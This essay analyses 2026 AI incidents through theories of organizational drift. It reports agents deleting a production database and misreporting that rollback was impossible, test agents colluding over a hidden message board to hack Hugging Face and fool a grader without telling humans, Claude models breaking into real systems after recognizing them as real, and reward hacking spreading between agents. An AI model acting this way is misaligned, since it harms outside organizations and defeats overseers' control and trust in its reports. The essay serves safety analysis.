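Users seem to focus on the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated from about 400,000 sessions that users make 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents said they step in while the agent is working, and 62 percent said they would never give an agent access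 to sensitive data.

But the rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are watching more closely. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. Suppose users interrupt 1 percent of turns when they approve each step and 21 percent when approval is automatic. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20 to 40 percent, the overall interruption rate rises from 5 to 9 percent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 5, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 21 = 9). This matches Anthropic's figures without users becoming more watchful in either mode.

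Users mostly interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the most common reason in Anthropic's data was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

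Wu and colleagues also checked whether developers who gave agents more freedom compensated by taking more care in other ways. Those developers approved more actions without close review and used no more safeguards than anyone else.

Watching an agent works well when it edits copies of files in an isolated environment, where any mistake is easy to undo. It works badly when the agent has access to a company's live data, because a deletion can finish before anyone reads the command. One engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so each one is unwatched much of the time.

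### Anthropic replaces the human check

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews actions that could do harm and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

The automated check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. The experiment is the better comparison because the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

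For most users, this is probably an improvement. By June, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with every permission check off, and almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run some commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Still, Anthropic judged the new check against how much users were actually reviewing, which by then was very little. Originally, a person was supposed to read and understand each request. The automated check may be a step down from that, and Anthropic itself wrote in March that it was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure." The company still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

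Another option was to make the requests rarer and more informative. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without checking them, which suggests that people check more when they have something concrete to look at.

Compensation could also offset part of the gain. In the experiment, 86 percent of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11 percent got past the automated check. If auto mode led people to use agents so freely that the agents issued nearly eight times as many dangerous commands, as many would get through as before. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly as a way to let agents work for hours without interruption, and says that business customers who adopted it complete about 25 percent more code changes. That increase is far less than eightfold,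 but it measures finished work, not how much access people give their agents.

### Replit's agent deletes a database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent 12 days building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also instructed the agent in writing to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", according to SFist (2025). On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted his production database, which held the live data.

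The agent then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin's posts in LatestLY show that he tried one anyway and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of the feature that includes database changes, so the agent was wrong about the product it was part of. Much of the press coverage focused on a message in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model's explanation of its own behavior is more generated text, and is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

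The code freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation. Nothing in Replit's product enforced it, and the agent could change live data at any time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible." Within days, the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically. Fortune (2025) reported that the company also improved its rollback system and was developing a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking live code. According to Tom's Hardware, code freezes would be enforced in future.

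These are good repairs because they work even if the agent ignores its instructions and the user is not looking. They also suggest that the case is a poor example of drift. The public accounts do not show Replit or Lemkin removing a protection step by step, and the protection may have been inadequate from the start, as with Uber's test car. The model was also at fault because it disregarded a plain instruction. A better-behaved model might have left the database intact, but locking the database would have protected it even from this one.

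### Whether practical drift fits

Snook's theory starts from a written procedure that several groups rely on, but many people who use coding agents never had such a procedure. A hobbyist who turns off permission requests on a laptop is changing a default setting, and nobody else's safety depends on it. Rasmussen's gradient toward less effort explains this behavior better, because each approval request takes a little time and almost never alerts the user to a danger.

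Vaughan's theory does not fit exactly either, although Rehberger and Willison both use her term. NASA's engineers had seen damaged seals and decided that the damage was acceptable, whereas a user whose computer has never been wiped has seen no damage. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues who knew of incidents and still approved freely are closer to what Vaughan described, but a single survey cannot show whether they had once been more careful.

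Practical drift applies best inside organizations, where other people rely on the check. A security team may assume that engineers read what they approve, and the users of a public software project may assume that its reviewers read the code. The engineer with several sessions worked at a company where skipping permissions was too dangerous to allow, for security and legal reasons, but engineers hated the permission requests. Anthropic reports that at another customer, the payroll company Gusto, fatigue was pushing engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. Both accounts come from a company promoting a remedy, and neither includes the number of engineers who broke a rule.

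Agents make this gap easier to find than it was in Iraq, because software can record every request and answer, but few organizations seem to look for it. Only 20 percent of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do. An employer could also repeat Anthropic's experiment on its own staff by occasionally showing them a dangerous-looking request that does nothing and counting how many refuse it.

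## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skill, too many to check on individually as a programmer can with a few coding agents. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI did not find out for nine days.

### The attack and how it ended

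The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was meant to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI also switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most or all of the remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers can use a version of that model.

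METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest count. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to leave messages in an internal store of software packages, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. These were a small minority of the agents in the test, but they included more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already established on this message board when the attack began.

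According to OpenAI, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took login credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not stop the agents. A large share of them quit at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On July 19, a security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems. Agents in later test runs had taken control of part of its cloud infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these agents could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. While tracing that activity,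 OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They called Hugging Face, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20 and disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

### What drew the agents in

Many ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board. The instructions allowed agents to use only one specified flaw for each task. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without using that flaw, but they expected an automated grader to check their method as well. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's grader did not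 actually check the method, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR classified the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 percent were mainly looking for information about the grader, and about 30 percent were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. These categories overlap, since another agent's record could help with either goal. METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and had far too much text to read in that time, so it left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

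Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that told one. Some still refused to take certain other actions. When one agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher from a hacked account, another vetoed it because it would deceive a person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

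OpenAI traced part of this behavior to training. When a tool was missing or broken, the research model had sometimes completed its task by breaking into another part of the system, and the training process had rewarded it for succeeding. Such attempts became more frequent over at least one training run, much as people tend to keep using a shortcut that has worked once. OpenAI measured the increase only afterward, when it reviewed old training records.

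### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's design gave each agent its own closed environment. Agents could get extra software from the internal package store without connecting to the internet. But many test and training runs used the same store with the same login, so the store connected agents that the design was supposed to separate. OpenAI wrote that its controls balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time.

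Security tools monitored the network, and staff were on call to respond to alerts. OpenAI also had automated monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it used them mainly on the coding agents its employees used, rather than on research tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that nothing alerted the researchers running the test.

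Staff had seen parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board a month later |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
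| July 5 | After heavy use by agents crashed the package store, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the flaws it had found, and resumed testing on July 7 |

Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart and had a new message board by the end of July 8.

The June 27 decision is the closest this incident comes to normalization of deviance. Responders recognized that the agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended, and let the test continue. They also had a ready explanation for the alert, because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. NASA engineers likewise had a familiar explanation for O-ring damage, the stronger leak check. But OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons, and one decision cannot show that they had grown used to such alerts.

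In July, OpenAI did not treat the problem as normal. It shut down the package store, removed the shared login from new research runs and reported the flaw to the store's developer. But this repair addressed how the agents had gained control, not the fact that they were looking for ways out and helping one another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. An internal team had seen it in May, and responders had seen it in June. This is an example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy, since others in the company knew about the board but that knowledge had not reached the people who decided to restart.

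Almost all of this rests on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded the events of May and the question of whether the safeguards were adequate. The role of commercial pressure is unclear. Convenience explains the shared login, because researchers needed the package store for their work, but it is not known whether a release date affected the decision to resume testing after two days.

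The warnings also matter in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, which alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August. That month, OpenAI attributed the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI could have known about each of these in advance. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and its staff had seen the messages. It was easier to predict that agents would leave the test environment, as they had already done in May, than that they would attack another company.

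### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI shut down the research model, barred high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly, and put several independent barriers around them. It also paused some of its other work on models. It extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour.

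The most important change may be that OpenAI now expects responders to pause the test if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. Thiokol's engineers faced the same default before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters would fail. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who has the authority to stop a test and which teams must take part, which suggests that this had been unclear.

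OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company designed the system knowing what had happened. Dealing with false alarms will be harder. If a test runs 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert about one in 1,000 of them, staff would get 20 false pages, each with a deadline and a requirement to pause the work. The testers in Anthropic's permission experiment became less careful after 50 requests. OpenAI could guard against similar carelessness by counting how often its responders dismiss an alert and checking a sample of those decisions.

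*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment. By then the company had had about two months to tighten its isolation.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems.

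In all three, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and in one or more of them it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognized that the target was real, and it carried on.
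- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

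Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of records. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the company found a fourth case in August while gathering material for an independent review by METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January, seven months before anyone noticed. When Anthropic published a longer account in September, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company had since widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more cases.

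Ordinary spot checks would probably not have caught these incidents. The three incidents found in the first search involved six of 141,006 runs. Someone reading the records of 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing at least one of the six. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything either.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is fair to the extent that a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to believe it. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after recognizing that a company was real. Another case also weakens the argument. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. Anthropic's *Improving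 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfigured machine cannot explain those actions.

### A shared practice and stronger models

The immediate causes at the two companies differed. OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, whereas the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open. Those facts alone would suggest two separate mistakes.

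But both companies had removed the safeguards that customers get and were relying on isolation to keep the models away from real systems. Anthropic says removing them is standard for tests meant to measure a model's full ability. Neither company was reading its agents' records closely enough to notice when the isolation failed. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

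Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI said the practice extends beyond security tests. According to Gioino, he told reporters in September that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies often run them without internal safeguards. Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not name one, so his remarks add little evidence to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted about their own tests.

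When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the missing safeguards in place, using the standing instructions and software that customers' agents use, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. These results are early, and OpenAI has a reason to reassure its customers. If they are roughly right, the same model can be far more dangerous inside the company than outside it, and someone who reads only about tests of the customer version would not learn this.

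None of this shows that the practice had become looser. Anthropic has run security tests since February 2025, starting with a set of 40 exercises, and there is no sign that it once kept the safeguards on and later dropped them. But the models got better at hacking, and a connection left open by accident would probably have mattered much less with the models of early 2025. In Rasmussen's terms, the boundary of safe performance moved toward the companies while they went on working as before, so their margin shrank without the small changes in practice that define drift.

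The cluster of disclosures in the summer of 2026 is also weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic looked for such cases because OpenAI had reported one, and the oldest one it found was from January. Other companies may have had incidents in 2025 that nobody has looked for. To show drift, an investigator would need dated records of how each company configured its tests, showing, for example, when OpenAI first let separate runs share a login. OpenAI warned in its August report that security gaps often come from "several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks", which is close to a definition of drift, but it was describing computer systems in general.

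### Cheating that spreads between agents

The agent that wrote "peers doing it" gave other agents' conduct as a reason for its own. Testing whether it would have behaved differently without them takes an experiment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which worked from a shared record of their teammates' work. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid preregistered the experiments, fixing the design and planned comparisons of each one before running it.

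Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy the tests and had to report a task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore failed the faulty test or reported it. In most experiments, an automatic label marked each teammate's code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. The table shows the main results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model Vaid used most.

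| Situation | Cheated without exposure | Cheated after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat is in the record | 4% | 94% |
| A new problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| A new problem for a fresh agent that has only the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |
| A neighbor cheats, in networks of 256 agents | 2% | 44% |

The label made a large difference even when the cheat was identical. When one line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. A warning from an honest teammate also worked much better before acceptance than after it. With a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was marked as accepted.

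Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take acceptance as permission, or the record may give an agent stuck on an impossible test a working method it lacked. The effect of the label supports the first explanation. The second probably contributes too, because 34 percent of agents cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

The results have limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat himself. Cheating did not always carry over from one problem to the next. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Behavior also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which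 an earlier Claude copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model did.

Even so, the experiments expose a weakness in testing models one at a time. Suppose an agent cheats 4 percent of the time when it has seen no cheating and 94 percent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. A tester who runs it alone would report a rate of 4 percent. In a team of 16, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round is about 48 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁶). If every agent then reads the record of accepted work, the same model's average rate in the second round is about 47 percent (0.48 × 94 + 0.52 × 4). A company that deploys agents in teams therefore has to test them in teams, with such a record for them to read.

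The behavior of Vaid's agents resembles normalization of deviance because an accepted violation serves as a precedent for the next one. But the people Vaughan studied changed their judgment over years of formal reviews, while the agents could change their behavior after reading a single file. The rule against cheating stayed in the agents' instructions throughout, and an automatic label marked their violations as accepted. When a fresh agent took over with only the notes, most of the effect disappeared, whereas NASA's tolerance of damage persisted after a change of managers. The OpenAI staff who read the June alert and let the test continue are the people to study there for normalization in Vaughan's sense.

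## The 2026 pauses: AI companies that slowed down

In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic both halted work they would normally have hurried to finish. These halts are the best evidence that AI companies don't always drift toward the boundary of safe performance.

| Announced | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | The break-in, and signs that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned training run | Two weeks; no end date for the largest run | Tighter isolation and monitoring; for the largest run, better evidence of alignment from smaller ones |
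| Anthropic, September 1 | Its models' unauthorized actions in security tests | Some security tests of unreleased models; higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks; longer for some training | Manual review or better monitoring |
| OpenAI, late September | Agents that exceeded their instructions on US government websites | Training of its latest models | No end date | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |
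| OpenAI, September 28 | Poor results in internal safety tests | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent | None, since OpenAI moved on to later models |
| Anthropic, November 30 | No incident; a "higher standard of safety" | Pretraining (initial training) of its next model; general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for pretraining; no end date for releases | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

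### OpenAI's halts

Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, was a second reason for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. It looked capable enough at hacking that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow its development until the right safeguards were ready, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra about a month later.

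Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on products continued throughout the pause. OpenAI wrote that its new security measures came at "great cost" and delayed its research. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company reportedly preparing a trillion-dollar share offering.

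The September halt came hours after an announcement that OpenAI was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another case, agents had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither incident appears to have exposed nonpublic data. OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has met its condition for resuming, which is that it be "confident" in its safeguards.

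Three days later, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to push ahead without the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

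OpenAI got this kind of decision wrong in April 2025, when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. But comparing each model with the previous one catches only sudden declines. If OpenAI blocked any model whose rate of deception rose by more than one percentage point, the rate could still rise by 0.8 points per release and climb from 2 to 6 percent over five releases. A fixed limit on the rate would prevent this gradual climb.

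OpenAI had also pulled back, on a smaller scale, before the break-in. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that got around the barriers of its test environment to post its results on a public website. OpenAI suspended employees' access to the model, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company did not apply what it had learned to its research tests in time, and in July agents in those tests broke out on a much larger scale.

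### Anthropic's halts

On August 14, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, the company disclosed that it had paused some training. The statements are compatible because the pause covered only the riskier training environments. However, outsiders learned of the pause only after most of the training had resumed.

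Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Each team had to meet fixed security criteria before returning to its old job, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria are harder to loosen than a manager's sense that security is good enough, provided the company sets them before the teams want to leave.

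The November halt went further. It came nine months after Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and Amodei said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January and delayed the full internal use of another frontier model. It kept selling its existing models and moved more than 100 technical staff from improving capabilities to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

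Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead. How much of its lead Anthropic would actually lose depends on what its rivals do, and OpenAI had been stopping work too.

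Anthropic's shares, which had dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before, rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that delays do not always lower a company's share price.

### Counter-gradients in 2026

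In late June, before any of these halts, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving each customer's access. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The request addressed what customers might do with the model. Less than three weeks later, agents running on a GPT-5.6 model joined the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own test, where limits on customer access did not apply.

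On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers and that both companies endorsed the letter within hours, so it was hardly a revolt against management. OpenAI had stopped the test behind the break-in eight days before the letter, though some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. The letter may have made a longer pause easier to announce.

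In September, company leaders themselves called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that developers had to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He also thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. That argument adds pressure to speed up, and companies will be able to use it whenever they want to end a pause.

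OpenAI's commitment to give outside evaluators access became less specific within ten days. On September 12, Altman said evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later, OpenAI offered outside groups access to models during training but named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). Anthropic named a firm, Accenture, and will pay it at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist. Rasmussen described how the societies that certified ships came under the influence of shipowners in much the same way.

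President Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China. Days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, with AI companies. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before it is settled what the auditors should check.

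### Waiting periods

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down." Setting a minimum testing period in advance would be one way to achieve this. OpenAI had no such minimum when it shortened its testing for GPT-4o and o3.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can improve itself. After training a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to a shorter wait of 14 days before it uses any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" in research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

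A waiting period is easier to keep under pressure because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous, as Thiokol's engineers were asked to do about the launch and could not. The wording of Anthropic's commitment is more open to dispute, because the company decides which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. It also has to judge the purpose of each use, but an engineer who uses the new model to speed up ordinary software work may speed up research as well. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends to everyone else, though he says Anthropic may lengthen it.

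Even the full wait might not delay superintelligence much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting group's model of how AI progress could accelerate. In that simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers kept using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two". The result depends on one forecasting model. A wait can also be useful even if it barely slows the industry, since testers may find a serious fault before the new AI model starts working on its successor.

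*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a rule that depends less on the company's judgment. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days afterward, employees could use that version only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and could rise to 90, since some faults in stronger models take longer to appear. Because the rule blocks every use except safety testing, nobody would have to decide whether a project counts as capabilities research.

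Wang's rule also covers improvements made in small steps, because it applies to any model substantially more capable than the last one that completed its wait. Suppose "substantially" means 10 percent and each new model is 4 percent better than the one before. If the company compared each model only with its predecessor, it would never have to wait. Under Wang's rule, the third model would be about 12 percent better than the last one that completed its wait, so the company would have to test it for the full period.

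The emergency exception and understaffed testing could both weaken the rule. An auditor could allow early use of one named version to deal with a specific emergency, subject to later confirmation. That exception is narrow, but NASA's waivers were also meant for particular cases, and the booster manager ended up signing one for every flight. A company could also assign fewer testers once the law guaranteed them more days, and two testers do less work in ten days than ten testers do in a week. A rule on testing time therefore needs a matching rule on what the developer must test.

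### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Others worry about capture without opposing regulation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted independent oversight that companies could not use for their own benefit.

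Amodei's plan includes two terms that a company seeking protection would normally oppose. He wants a federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that following the law should not protect a company from being sued for the harm it causes. The waiting period would also mainly delay the leading companies, since small companies seldom train models that advance the frontier.

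This answer works well for waiting periods but less well for audits. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company a smaller share of its budget than they cost a small one, and Anthropic's payments to Accenture show how an audited company can become an important customer of its auditor. The remedy is public or pooled funding for auditors, which Anthropic says it favors, rather than dropping audits.

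### Seeing the boundary or crossing it

Three of the five halts came at least partly after the companies had crossed a boundary, since their agents had already broken into other organizations' systems or exceeded their instructions. The evidence about Astra was an advance warning, and OpenAI acted on it as its framework required. But the warning came a few weeks after the break-in, so nobody can tell how strictly OpenAI would have applied the framework if the break-in had not happened.

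The other two halts came before the models had caused any known harm. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through testing while the model was still internal. Anthropic delayed its next model before training began, 20 days after announcing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. Both companies acted "proactively", as a pseudonymous commentator known as Roon had urged after the first pauses.

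Most likely, the companies learned roughly where the boundary was by crossing it, and then stopped short of it at least twice. This reversed the drift, but in Rasmussen's model the reversal lasts only as long as the counter-gradients do. At NASA, budget pressure had returned within ten years of the Challenger accident.

The new safeguards may lose value sooner than that, even if nobody loosens them. OpenAI's August repairs relied partly on monitoring models' written reasoning. Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced them, Pachocki wrote that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", because newer models can manipulate their written reasoning or complete complex tasks without any. If this continues, OpenAI would have to keep adding safeguards to maintain the safety margin it gained by pausing.

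## What the cases share, where they differ and whether drift explains them

Most of the AI cases involve pressure and some kind of warning, but far fewer show the gradual change that distinguishes drift from an ordinary mistake.

| Case | Earlier limit | Pressure | Change in steps | Warning, and who knew | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
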